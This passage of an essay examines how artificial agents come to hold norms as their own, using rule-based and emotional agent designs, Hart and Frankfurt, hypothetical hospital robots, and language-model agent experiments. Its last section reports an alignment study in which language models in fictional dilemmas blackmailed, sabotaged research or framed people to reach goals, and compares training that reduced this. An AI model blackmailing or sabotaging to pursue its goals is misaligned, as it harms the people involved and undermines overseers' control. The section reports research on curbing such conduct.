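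Deci and Ryan support their view with experiments that began in the 1970s. When researchers paid people to do something interesting and then stopped paying them, people did less of it than they had at the start. Threats, surveillance and deadlines also reduced people's interest. A review of 128 studies found that rewards had this effect when they were tangible and people had to do something to earn them. An earlier review had called the effect largely a myth. Deci and Ryan dismiss that review as badly flawed, but they are not neutral because they co-wrote the later one.

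This evidence has limited relevance to norms because people already enjoyed the activities studied. A fine can't reduce someone's enjoyment of stopping at red lights if they never enjoyed it. The 1994 experiment is more relevant because it used a boring task. In it, people internalized more when the researchers emphasized choice over control.

The two sides agree more about explanations. In the EMIL work, a sanction that includes a message about the norm has more effect than punishment alone, and in the 1994 experiment, people internalized more when they knew why the task mattered. The two sides still disagree about punishment alone, which always raises the norm's salience in EMIL-I-A, even if only slightly.

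In the 2013 experiment *Punish and Voice*, groups played a contribution game with punishment, messages or both. The researchers recruited 144 students at the University of Valencia, with twelve groups of four in each condition. A player who sent a message named an amount that one should contribute and chose one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it is what one should do, or that there would otherwise be consequences. Players who could also punish gave the first reason more often.

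Andrighetto and colleagues report that only groups that could do both earned more in rounds 11 to 20 than in the first ten rounds. Their earnings rose by about 12%, as their gains from higher contributions outweighed their losses from punishment. In the later rounds, they also earned 31% more than groups that could only punish.

In the final ten rounds, when players could neither punish nor send messages, contributions as a share of each condition's own average in the first ten were:

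- 60% in groups that had been able to punish
- 61% in groups that had been able to send messages
- 110% in groups that had been able to do both

By this measure, punishment did no more lasting damage than friendly or unfriendly advice, and the two together had a lasting benefit. This is some evidence against the idea that penalties undermine people's motives. But the experiment had no groups that went through all thirty rounds without punishment or messages, so it is unclear whether punishment eased or worsened the later fall.

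The experiment also measured only what people contributed. A player who kept contributing after round 20 might have come to value fairness, might have expected the others to continue, or might not have bothered to change. Once enforcement ended, cooperation fell faster among the researchers' simulated agents, which give equal weight to their own payoffs and to the norm, than among people. The researchers suggest that people may have tried to resist the decline. Even if the simulation had matched people's behaviour perfectly, it would not have shown why they contributed, because, as Neumann pointed out, models with different assumptions can produce the same results. Asking the players how free they felt and whether they valued contributing, as in the 1994 experiment, would have revealed more about their motives.

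The effect of a penalty may also depend on what people think motivated the punisher. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when they paid outsiders to punish selfish players, the punished players contributed less to others. They argue that the payment makes it harder to learn about the norm and the punisher's motives from the punishment. EMIL-I-A's formula doesn't include such motives, so a sanction from someone who profits from it raises salience as much as any other. The 1998 theory comes closer, because its agents check whether the issuer of a norm is serving a private interest, but they don't apply this check to penalties.

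### Programs with guilt and shame

The designs described so far mostly leave out emotions, which Neumann sees as one of the main differences between software agents and people. *Normative Emotional Agents*, by Argente, Del Val and colleagues, reviews attempts to add them and proposes an architecture. In its example, emotions can strengthen a bad norm as well as a good one. Taxi drivers are waiting in line for customers when one driver skips to the front. The others get angry, and he may feel shame. If their rejection affects him enough, he may internalize a private norm of complying with the rules. But if he mostly enjoys the extra money, he may instead internalize a norm of putting his profits first.

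*Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) built and tested agents of this kind. In its simulation, 400 agents need food from a store that serves eight at a time, and the norm is to wait in line. Agents lose health at every step and die if it reaches zero. Those that see another agent jump the line express negative emotions toward it, which cause it to feel shame or guilt. The emotions of nearby agents also magnify the consequences an agent expects when choosing what to do.

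The researchers compared four societies. Obedient agents always wait in line. Anarchic agents jump the line when they cannot get food. Sanctioning agents learn from rewards and penalties for keeping or breaking the norm. Noe agents also consider emotions and the likely outcomes of their actions. The results are averages over ten runs of 3,000 steps:

| Society | Norm kept | Deaths | Average waiting time |
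|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

The Noe society established the norm after about 100 steps, compared with 1,500 for the sanctioning society. The sanctioning society had a short waiting time, but agents that had learned to wait died in line while others pushed ahead of them.

Tzeng and colleagues conclude that emotions help to enforce norms. But the Noe agents also considered outcomes, including the severe penalty for dying, while the sanctioning agents did not. A society whose agents considered outcomes but had no emotions would have shown how much each contributed. Noe also did little better than the obedient society, whose agents had no emotions and no choice about whether to comply.

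Guilt and shame in Noe agents are the same negative number, which fades within two steps, and an agent that violates the norm while feeling bad loses one point. In the agent's decision, this works much like a small self-imposed fine. That is a fair sketch of introjection, but more of it cannot produce identification, because the number does not represent why waiting in line is worthwhile. Some of the shame depends on other agents' anger, and the researchers did not test whether Noe agents would keep waiting in line if nobody reacted to violations.

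## Following a rule and holding it as one's own

If Noe agents went on waiting in line when nobody reacted to violations, their compliance would not depend on other agents' anger. But a designer could get the same behavior by making it impossible to jump the line. Holding a norm as one's own must involve something more, and the designs and theories described so far suggest three answers:

- *The norm is among the agent's own goals.* Neumann's proposal for BOID works this way, since a rule becomes the agent's own when it moves from the obligations to the desires.
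- *The agent would keep the norm without enforcement.* This is what EMIL-I-A's designers mean by internalization.
- *The agent endorses the norm for reasons.* People at Kohlberg's highest level do this when they judge a law by the values behind it.

In philosophy, H. L. A. Hart asked what it means to accept a rule, and Harry Frankfurt asked the closely related question of what makes a desire a person's own.

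### Hart on accepting a rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart used the term "internal point of view" for the attitude of people who do something because a rule requires it. He argued that these people are missing from theories that explain law by its penalties, such as John Austin's theory that legal rules are threats backed by sanctions. Such theories describe the law from the standpoint of a "bad man", who cares about it only to avoid punishment.

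As Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, the name "internal point of view" is confusing because the bad man is also an insider, living under the law like everyone else. But he does not accept the rule as a standard for the whole group. On Shapiro's reading, someone who accepts a rule intends to follow it, criticizes people who break it, does not object when others criticize them, and uses words like "ought" and "wrong" in such criticism. A habit involves none of this, so someone who often says "um" does not reproach herself for saying it too rarely.

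Hart thought that people might accept a legal system out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, tradition or a wish to do as others do. They may even accept rules that they recognize as morally objectionable. Shapiro gives the example of judges who apply the law simply to pick up their paychecks. These judges take the internal point of view, although they might stop applying the law if the state stopped paying them. People who accept a rule in Hart's sense may therefore still depend on rewards to follow it, and may not endorse it for good reasons. Kaplan (2022), in *The Internal Point of View*, argues that philosophers still lack an adequate account of this attitude.

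An EMIL-I-A agent in the file-sharing network can look, by Shapiro's criteria, very much like someone who accepts a rule before it has internalized the norm. While it still shares files only to avoid penalties, it can sanction agents that refuse and tell others that they must share. It can also become more likely to sanction violations as the norm becomes more salient.

BOID agents show fewer of these signs. Broersen and colleagues focus on a single agent, and other agents matter only to the extent that its norms and commitments reflect them. A BOID agent will not criticize anyone unless its designer adds rules for doing so.

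### Frankfurt on desires that are one's own

Unwelcome desires are a problem for the first answer. The philosopher Greenspan discusses a smoker who has firmly sided with her health but smokes because she has an immediate desire to. The desire is hers in the sense that it is in her mind and moves her to act, but she does not endorse it. The same can be true of a norm. A man whose parents taught him never to leave food on his plate may feel an urge to finish every meal long after deciding that the rule is silly.

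Frankfurt dealt with such cases by looking at which desires people want to have. A second-order volition is a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. The smoker wants to act on her desire for health, so she identifies with that desire and not with her craving. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, describes identification as forming second-order volitions, endorsing a first-order desire and acting on it. Chen thinks this captures what makes something really one's own.

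Frankfurt called someone without second-order volitions a "wanton". Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* illustrates this with an addict who wants both to take a drug and to abstain, but has no volition about which desire should prevail.

By this standard, agents built on BOID or EMIL-I-A are wantons, and so are agents that only weigh penalties, because none of them has desires about its own motives. A selfish BOID agent, for example, cannot wish that it were less selfish. In his 2020 talk, Broersen listed self-knowledge among the things that BOID does not model.

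Frankfurt's account requires endorsement but leaves open what the endorsement should rest on. The third answer also requires reasons. Castelfranchi gives grounds for doubting this requirement. He holds that people should obey a norm even when they don't understand its purpose, which means handing over some of their own judgment. He calls this alienation. He thinks it is partly unavoidable, because nobody can understand the aims of every public decision, but suggests that it should rest on trust rather than fear.

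However, someone who follows a rule on trust can still have reasons for following it. A patient may not know why she has to take her pills eight hours apart, but she may have good reasons to trust her doctor. The third answer is plausible only if it allows reasons of this kind.

### Five tests

Suppose that delivery robots share the paths of a hospital site, where the rule is to keep right. Driving on the left is sometimes quicker. A manager takes robots that drive on the left out of service for an hour. Each of the following tests changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was:

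1. **Remove the penalty.** The manager stops taking robots out of service.
2. **Repeal the norm.** The hospital withdraws the rule.
3. **Remove the further goal.** A robot loses whatever goal it served by keeping right.
4. **Let peers defect.** The other robots start driving on the left.
5. **Offer a good reason to revise the norm.** A new ward opens onto the right-hand side of one path, and robots that keep right there endanger patients at the door.

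The three answers lead to different expectations. If a norm is an agent's own because it is one of the agent's goals, the agent should keep it in tests 1, 2 and 4. Test 3 shows whether the agent pursues that goal for its own sake. If independence from enforcement is enough, only test 1 matters. If the agent must endorse the norm for reasons, test 5 matters most, and the agent should keep the norm in the other tests as long as its reasons for it hold.

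### How five robots respond

**Built-in constraint.** This robot's model of the world contains no state that results from driving on the left. The model also doesn't represent penalties, the rule, other robots' compliance or any purpose, so the first four tests change nothing. In test 5, the robot may detect the patients, but it still cannot consider moving to the left.

The **social BOID agent** is a robot with an obligation to keep right and a desire to take the shorter side, and it applies the obligation first. Its rules do not mention penalties or what other robots do, and its obligation serves no further goal, so it keeps right in tests 1, 3 and 4.

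If a hospital repeals its rule to keep right, its robot's response depends on how the designer wrote the obligation. If the obligation is just "keep right", the robot follows it until someone deletes it. If it is "when the hospital's rule is in force, keep right", the robot stops applying it once it learns of the repeal. With the second wording, the robot resembles Hart's "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what that is.

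For test 5, suppose the robot also has a higher-ranked obligation not to endanger patients and, for the path beside the ward, the belief rule "if I do not endanger patients, I do not keep right." The robot applies the higher obligation, concludes that it will not keep right, and passes the ward on the left. It has made an exception, but its obligation to keep right is unchanged. If the designer had instead written the belief rule as "if I keep right, I endanger patients", the robot would have kept right, because BOID agents cannot reason backwards from a false conclusion.

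**Selfish BOID agent.** This robot has the same rules but applies its desire first. It drives on the left where that is shorter and keeps right where it has no preference. Tests 1, 3 and 4 do not change this pattern, and a repeal changes it only if the obligation depends on the rule being in force. In test 5, the robot moves to the left beside the ward unless the right-hand side is shorter, in which case it stays on the right and endangers the patients.

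The **penalty-weighing agent** is a robot that uses Lopez y Lopez's pressured strategy. Keeping right hinders its goal of arriving early, but the penalty, an hour out of service, would hinder its more important goal of finishing the day's deliveries, so it keeps right. It rejects the norm if the manager removes the penalty or if it no longer has the goal of finishing its deliveries, because breaking the rule would then threaten none of its goals. If the hospital repeals the rule, the robot has no norm to consider.

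The strategy does not take other robots' behavior into account, so the robot keeps right even when they defect. In test 5, the robot passes the ward on the left only if protecting patients is one of its goals and outweighs the deliveries it would lose.

**EMIL-I-A.** This robot has ten neighbors and has internalized the norm, which has a salience of 1. It no longer considers the penalty or its own deliveries, so tests 1 and 3 have no immediate effect. A repeal has no immediate effect either. The robot keeps right as long as its neighbors keep the norm salient.

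The result of test 4 depends on whether the manager punishes the defectors. If all ten neighbors drive on the left and the manager does nothing, the robot's weighted cues total 0.99 − 6.60 = −5.61. With the scaling value of 5 from the file-sharing example, salience reaches 0 in nine rounds. The robot can then go back to calculating, provided that a rival norm such as keeping left has gained some salience. If the manager punishes all ten, the cues total 0.99 + 3.30 = 4.29, the same as if all ten had kept right, and salience stays at 1. Salience falls only if at least half of the defectors go unpunished.

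In test 5, even if someone explains the danger to the robot, it keeps right beside the ward unless its designer has listed this kind of situation as an emergency. This is because its estimate of salience does not take reasons into account.

The table summarizes the results. "No change" means that the selfish robot still keeps right only where it does not want to do otherwise.

| Agent | Penalty removed | Norm repealed | Further goal removed | Peers defect | Good reason to revise |
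|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in constraint | Keeps right | Keeps right | Has no such goal, keeps right | Keeps right | Keeps right |
| Social BOID | Keeps right | Keeps right, unless its obligation depends on the rule being in force | Has no such goal, keeps right | Keeps right | Can make an exception, but does not revise the norm |
| Selfish BOID | No change | No change, unless its obligation depends on the rule being in force | Has no such goal, no change | No change | Can make an exception if no desire prevents it |
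| Penalty-weighing | Stops | Stops | Stops | Keeps right | Makes an exception if patients matter more to it than its deliveries |
| EMIL-I-A | Keeps right | Keeps right while the norm stays salient | Keeps right | May stop if at least half of the defectors go unpunished | Keeps right |

### Why persistence is not enough

Persistent behavior is not enough for an agent to hold a norm as its own. The robot with the built-in constraint keeps to the right in every test, but it represents no norm, and neither does a train that stays on its track.

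One could also require that the agent represent the norm and be able to break it. That would exclude the constraint, but the selfish BOID robot would still meet the second answer's requirement that compliance not depend on enforcement. The robot keeps right without the threat of a penalty when it has no preference, but breaks the rule whenever the left is shorter. Similarly, someone might return lost wallets even when nobody is looking, but only if she has no use for the money. Her compliance doesn't rest on enforcement, but that doesn't show how much weight she gives the norm.

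Passing the fourth test does not necessarily show conviction. An EMIL-I-A robot may keep the norm when everyone around it defects, but only because it sees the defectors being punished, and the formula gives seeing punishment the same weight as seeing compliance. To find out whether the robot would keep the norm without enforcement or others' compliance, a researcher would have to remove both at once.

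An agent may need others to learn a norm without needing them to keep it. Batzke and Ernst (2023), in *Conditions and Effects of Norm Internalization*, simulated agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of three and found that cooperative partners generally made it easier to internalize a norm. Most people also learn their norms among people who behave well, and they can still hold a norm as their own if they can later keep it among people who don't.

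Of the five robots, only EMIL-I-A has internalized the norm, because it alone used to keep right for fear of penalties and then changed. Suppose an engineer copies its complete memory into a new robot. The copy will respond to all five tests exactly as the original does, although it has never feared a penalty. If owning a norm depends only on how an agent holds it now, the copy owns the norm as much as the original does. Internalization would then be one way of coming to own a norm, but an agent could own a norm without having internalized it.

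### Giving up a norm for a good reason

For years, many nurses put babies to sleep on their stomachs, partly to prevent choking. Around 1990, studies linked this position to sudden infant death, and health authorities began to recommend putting babies on their backs. A nurse who had followed the old rule because she cared about the babies had good reason to drop it. A colleague who kept following it was more persistent but understood less about why the rule had mattered.

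An agent that holds a norm for reasons should therefore sometimes give it up. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in September 1967, a driver who had kept left for thirty years to avoid collisions had to switch for the same reason. The repeal of the old rule and the behavior of other drivers were both good grounds for dropping the norm. Defection by free riders is not a good ground, but EMIL-I-A cannot distinguish it from good ones.

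Test 3 is also easy to misread. The penalty-weighing robot stops keeping right when it no longer cares about its deliveries, and the clean-air program from the 1998 theory stops limiting emissions when the houses next door are empty. Both drop the norm because the goal it served has gone, but only the clean-air program's goal explains why it followed that particular norm. The robot's goal was connected to keeping right only by the manager's penalty. If the manager had attached the same penalty to another rule, such as flashing a light at every corner, the robot would have followed it just as faithfully.

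So the third answer has to specify what kind of reason counts. Fear of a penalty is a reason to comply, but it does not depend on what the norm prescribes or whether its source deserves trust.

The clean-air program can also revise its goal to some extent. It aims for low sulfur emissions only as long as it believes that they keep the air clean. If it learned that another pollutant was doing the damage, it would have grounds to control that pollutant instead. A BOID* agent, as designed by Pandžić and colleagues, likewise represents the purpose that a norm serves. Both agents can respond to reasons about how to achieve a purpose, but neither can consider whether the purpose itself is worth having.

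### Can behavior show whether an agent owns a norm?

A skeptic might object that the five tests look only at behavior, and that agents can behave alike for different reasons. The table partly supports this objection. Without its additional rules about patients, a social BOID robot with an unconditional obligation would behave exactly like the robot with the built-in constraint, although only the BOID robot represents a norm. A programmer could also program a robot to look up the ideal response to each of the five tests in a list.

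More tests would help, but never completely, because the programmer could extend the list. With artificial agents, however, an engineer can usually read the program as well as watch the behavior. An observer who records only how often people comply and what happens to them if they don't takes what Hart called the "extreme" external point of view. Hart preferred to describe how the participants themselves regard a rule, which an observer can do without accepting the rule. An engineer who reads an agent's program is doing something similar. The entries in the table come from the agents' rules, and anyone who opened the imitation robot's program would find the list.

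Reading the program is not always enough either, because the name of the component that stores a rule proves little about whether the agent holds the rule as its own. The evidence is strongest when the program explains the agent's behavior and can be used to predict what it will do in situations nobody prepared it for. Such evidence is much harder to get for trained models, because nobody wrote their rules.

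### Are an artificial agent's norms really its designer's?

Broersen called the programmer the real moral source of a BOID agent's obligations. On this view, a robot that keeps to the right is only carrying out someone else's decision, and no test could show that the norm is its own.

People do not invent most of their norms. Children cannot yet judge the rules when their parents teach them what not to say. Shapiro notes that, for Hart, people can accept a rule for any reason, and Hart's own list of reasons includes an unreflecting, inherited attitude. If people had to invent a norm for it to be their own, hardly anyone would have norms of their own.

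EMIL-I-A complicates the objection further. Its designers supply the mechanism, but the agents pick up their norms from their neighbors. Many people learn their table manners the same way, so saying that the norms belong to the neighborhood and not to the agent would not distinguish these agents from people.

A better version of the objection is that the designer still controls the norm after it is in place. A child can grow up to question, and perhaps reject, what her parents taught her. The social BOID agent can make exceptions to its obligation, but only its designer can remove the obligation or change its rank. This objection would not apply to a designed agent that could examine a norm, find it unjustified and drop it, even if its designer had hoped it would keep the norm.

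The designer would still have built the agent's ability to examine norms, and could have built it to approve whatever the designer likes. Suppose a surgeon implanted in someone both a desire to keep right and a second-order volition endorsing it. Many people would deny that the norm was hers, even though she has the structure Frankfurt described. The case is less clear if the surgeon leaves her able to find out about the operation, reconsider the norm and reject it. Similarly, a designer who wants an agent to own its norms has to accept that it may reject some of them. Designers of safety-critical systems may have good reasons not to take that risk.

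Part of the disagreement may come from mixing up two questions. Scanlon observes that, over 25 years, Frankfurt's emphasis shifted from owning one's desires as a precondition of moral appraisal to an ideal of psychic health. If a delivery robot injures a patient, the designer may well be responsible, whatever the robot endorses. Who is responsible is a separate question from how the norm connects to the robot's other goals and what would lead the robot to give it up.

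### Does endorsing a norm start a regress?

If a norm becomes an agent's own only when the agent endorses it, a designer could try adding a rule such as "approve of keeping right". But this is another rule in the program, and it is unclear why it should belong to the agent any more than the rule to keep right does. The agent may also need to approve of its approval, and so on without end.

The philosopher Gary Watson raised this problem for Frankfurt in 1975, asking what gives a person's higher-order volitions any special relation to herself, since she could be a wanton about those too. Frankfurt's early answer was that a person can end the series by making a "decisive commitment" to a desire. Watson called this arbitrary because it just rules out asking about the next level. Frankfurt later conceded that the notion was "terribly obscure", as Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification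 and Satisfaction*.

Frankfurt's later reply compares commitment with checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures and checked it may stop when she is confident that another check would give the same result. She could go on, but stopping is not arbitrary. Peeters thinks Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress but do not provide sufficient grounds for personhood.

EMIL-I-A's requirement of ten identical decisions is a similar stopping rule. But each decision is about whether compliance benefits the agent, so repeating it ten times does not show whether the norm deserves the agent's support.

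Another reply avoids the higher levels. Watson himself pointed out that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. The nurse did not need to approve of her approval of the old rule. She compared the rule with new evidence about babies and with her concern for their safety. Her endorsement connected the norm to her other beliefs and values at the same level.

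This suggests that we can tell whether an endorsement is more than an extra rule by checking whether it changes the agent's responses to the five tests. If a designer adds "approve of keeping right" to the social BOID robot and changes nothing else, its responses all stay the same, so the approval is only an extra rule. If the robot instead stores why it keeps right, and drops the obligation when that reason no longer holds, its responses to tests 3 and 5 change. Broersen's idea of a component for general principles such as fairness could work like this, but only if a conflict with the principles could remove an obligation from the agent's list. If a conflict could only override the obligation in a particular case, the robot would again only be making exceptions.

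Every chain of reasons ends somewhere, so the lack of a further reason does not count against endorsement in particular. The nurse may have nothing more to say about why babies' safety matters, and a robot's concern for patients would probably have no deeper justification inside the robot. The nurse could still give a reason for the rule about sleeping positions, and she changed the rule when that reason turned out to be wrong.

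## Language-model agents: can the same tests be applied?

An engineer can open a BOID agent's program and find the rule that makes it keep right. A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, has no such written rule. It is a network of numerical parameters, which its developers train to predict text and then adjust so that its answers suit people. When the model refuses to help with a burglary, nobody can point to a place where it stores the refusal as an obligation or a desire.

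Some researchers get around this by building an agent around a language model and storing the agent's norms outside the model as ordinary text. Others train the model itself to have norms. An agent with stored norms is closer to the older designs, and most of the five tests for the delivery robots apply to it with little change.

### A café where agents learn not to smoke

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents CRSEC as the first normative architecture for groups of language-model agents. Each agent has a written description of its personality, job and preferences, and a database of personal norms. Each entry contains a norm in plain words, such as "no smoking indoors", and an importance score from 1 to 100. It also records whether the norm describes what people usually do or what they ought to do, and has two yes/no fields for whether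 the norm is active and whether it is valid.

A few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, start with norms that the language model has written to fit their descriptions. The others acquire norms as follows:

1. An agent that sees behavior in conflict with its own norms may start a conversation about it.
2. The language model looks for a norm in the other agent's record of the conversation, or in that agent's thoughts about what it has seen. It stores what it finds with both switches off.
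3. The agent runs four checks. The norm must match the conversation or thought it came from, must not duplicate a norm the agent already has, must have the right type, and must not conflict with the agent's existing norms.
4. If the norm passes, the agent turns both switches on. From then on, the instructions to the language model include the norm whenever the agent plans its day or turns a plan into actions.

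When the importance scores add up to more than a set threshold, the agent sorts its norms into groups and replaces each group with a more general norm.

These checks mainly catch the language model's mistakes. Unlike the checks in the 1998 theory, they do not test whether the speaker has authority or is serving a private interest. Nor does the agent check whether obeying would serve one of its goals. The last check also favors whichever norm arrives first, so an agent that has accepted "tip after meals" will reject "do not tip", however good the argument for it.

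Ren and colleagues placed ten agents, three of them norm entrepreneurs, in a simulated café for two simulated days. They ran the experiment five times, and each run took about a week and cost more than $500. Some agents liked to smoke in public or talk loudly, while all three entrepreneurs favored quiet and no smoking indoors. By the end of the second day, every agent had accepted both norms and was following them. Conflicts between agents rose at first and then almost disappeared.

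The agents started evenly split on tipping, but two of the three entrepreneurs supported it, and a norm of tipping emerged in every run. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the entrepreneurs' efforts. The check that favors norms that arrive early may also have helped, since more entrepreneurs were spreading tipping than its opposite.

Carlos, one of the agents, is a seasoned smoker. At 9:00 in the morning another agent tells him that his smoke is harmful, and he apologizes and puts out his cigarette. At 9:12 he is smoking again, and a norm entrepreneur tells him that the café strictly prohibits it. At 9:17 the norm passes the four checks. The next day he doesn't smoke indoors, and when another agent does, he reminds that agent of the norm.

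This looks a lot like a person coming to accept a rule, but the language model's training data almost certainly included text about smoking bans, so it is hard to tell how much Carlos learned in the café.

### Learning a norm that nobody states

Language models are good at recognizing familiar norms. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models thirty short stories about norms such as knocking before entering a room, and asked who had to do what and whether anyone had broken the norm. The two best models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, answered more than 96% of the questions correctly. The models did worse on comic-strip versions and on stories in which someone punishes bystanders for failing to punish a violator.

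Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether a model can work out a norm it has never met. They invented 48 deliberately silly norms, such as including a check mark in every message or writing "plok" in place of "therefore". In each experiment, a newcomer joins two agents that already follow one of these norms, and the three discuss difficult exam questions. The two agents share their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's message follows the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response." Nobody states the norm. EMIL-A would not learn the norm here, because it considers a possible norm only after it receives a message with a word such as "must".

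A newcomer that simply kept a record of its last ten debates almost never picked up the norm, even when it ran on one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. The researchers then added a separate module that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to resemble the other agents' messages, without stating any rule.
- *Infer + Edit* first writes down what the rule seems to be and then applies it.
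- *Theory of Mind* keeps notes on what each agent seems to believe about the norm, and revises its guess after every debate.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that the others accepted with messages that they refused to answer.

All of these modules improved on memory alone, but none worked reliably. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average. Across the modules, norms that required inserting a symbol or phrase were followed 61% of the time, and norms that required an exact count 17% of the time. Some differences had nothing to do with how hard the norm was. When Direct Edit used the model Qwen, it followed a norm of starting with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but a norm of starting with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

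In another experiment, the established agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. For example, an agent might write "side" in every message when the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the habits most. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind approaches, which use what the group punishes, reduced this copying but did not stop it.

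Wynn and colleagues then added a downside to copying by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the others long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the newcomers went on copying. With the strongest model in the module, both norm-following and accuracy on the exam questions fell by more than half. The word limit may account for some of this, since it leaves less room for reasoning even without a sonnet.

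EMIL-A would not make this mistake, because a habit that nobody prescribes never becomes a norm for it.

### Which of the five events do these modules implement?

Both systems have parts that correspond to some of the events at the red light:

| Event | CRSEC | Modules in *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Finds a norm in a conversation or thought | Three modules write a description of the norm, and Direct Edit does not |
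| Adoption | Turns the record's switches on after the checks | No separate step |
| Compliance | Reminds the agent of the norm when it plans and acts | Edits the newcomer's message |
| Internalization | No separate step | No separate step |
| Abandonment | Only when a more general norm replaces the old one | No separate step, though a new guess can replace an old one |

Direct Edit produces the right behavior most of the time without stating the rule, which shows that compliance can be common without explicit recognition of the rule.

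In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer also has no chance to refuse. The module corrects the newcomer's messages without changing how the newcomer writes. The judge that trains π-NoCCHIO is likewise separate from the agent, but the agent learns from it.

Carlos can refuse, because CRSEC only reminds him of the norm. He has internalized it in Morris-Martin and colleagues' sense, since his database contains a representation of it. It is unclear whether he has internalized it in the sense used by EMIL-I-A's designers. He does comply on the second day without a new reprimand, but he is in a café full of agents who would object if he lit a cigarette. A researcher could test this by leaving him alone there overnight, or by deleting the norm from his database. If Carlos went back to smoking after the deletion, his compliance depended on the reminder, and if he didn't, the language model's training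 probably contributed to his compliance.

### Norms with no designed mechanism

Most definitions of norms in artificial agents assume that someone designed the agents. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) note that some researchers say a norm has emerged when a given share of a population acts alike, anywhere from 35% to 100%. These researchers also assume a mechanism specified in advance, such as learning or punishment. That assumption holds when the experimenter built the agents, but nobody specified how a language model picks up norms, and nobody fully understands it. Anagnou and Salge therefore conclude that this definition cannot be used for language models.

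Looking for human abilities instead, such as understanding other people's beliefs, would find only those machine norms that happen to work like human ones. They therefore propose a definition based on behavior, adapted from research on animals. A group has a norm if three conditions hold:

1. Its members behave alike in some respect.
2. The members maintain this behavior socially. They can affect one another, they act as if something is at stake, and they can reward or punish one another by affecting that stake.
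3. Similar groups in similar conditions can settle on different behavior.

The third condition excludes competition that can have only one result. Firms that trade shares at high speed react to one another, and slow firms lose money, but every such market ends up as fast as the technology allows. Pricing algorithms, by contrast, arrived at different prices across 1,000 identical runs of an experiment, though they learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars.

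To test each condition in turn, researchers check whether behavior becomes more uniform, then remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another, and finally run the same system many times. Behavior that continues without rewards and punishments may still be a norm, provided the same community once maintained it, as with internalized human norms.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* applies the behavioral definition to an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who showed language models a question they could answer correctly, followed by several fictional participants who all gave the same wrong answer. In many cases the models switched to the wrong answer. This does not count as a norm under that definition, because the participants are just text and can neither react nor be affected. Anagnou and Salge call it an *emulated regularity*. Human communities maintained the pressure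 to agree, and the models learned the resulting behavior from their writing.

The model acts as though agreement matters to it, which has been called an *emulated stake*. Later experiments by Bito and colleagues (2026) support this. Models discussed a question that had no right answer and then voted. Five of the six models tested agreed with their peers more often when the ballot carried their name than when it was secret, and also when the vote would count in a performance review.

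Developers also reward models during training for answers that people prefer. Anagnou and Salge accept that this is a kind of social maintenance, but an unusual one. A dog that learns to sit for a treat already wanted the treat, whereas the developer supplies both the model's behavior and the model's only stake in it. The behavior also continues when the model is in use, although the rewards have stopped.

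By that measure, every trained model in use has already passed a version of the test that removes the penalty. This shows less than it seems to, because the model's parameters no longer change and so the end of the rewards cannot affect them. The same is true of π-NoCCHIO without its judge.

The behavioral definition describes norms that a group has, so the requirement that the same community once maintained the behavior need not apply to a norm that an individual holds. A woman who moves abroad and keeps taking off her shoes at the door has brought a norm with her, even if her new neighbors never had it. A language model that conforms because of what people wrote is like the robot whose memory an engineer copied from an EMIL-I-A agent, in that the origin of the behavior does not settle whether it is now the model's own.

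### Training on rules and training on reasons

If developers cannot write a norm directly into a model, they have to decide what to train it on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described its choices in some detail. Its document, Claude's constitution, sets out the values and character it wants the model to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments comparing ways of training a model to live up to the constitution.

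The experiments used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers tried several remedies:

| Additional training | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
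| A larger set of examples with such reasoning | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice worked with about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of examples, and it resembled the test much less, since the person faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

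Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can be more effective than showing the behavior alone, and that doing both seems to work best. I think the evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, that the quality of the reasons, or of the advice as a whole, may matter more than whether the examples include reasons. When they left out the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the unrevised answers presumably contained reasons too.

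In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through a further round of training, but that round also rewarded harmless behavior, so it was a weak test of whether the improvement would last. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a harder test, which has not yet been run. It would train a model on human feedback and then reward it only for completing tasks, to see whether the earlier behavior survives. It would also reverse the order and measure how much feedback it takes to undo habits the model acquired from the tasks.

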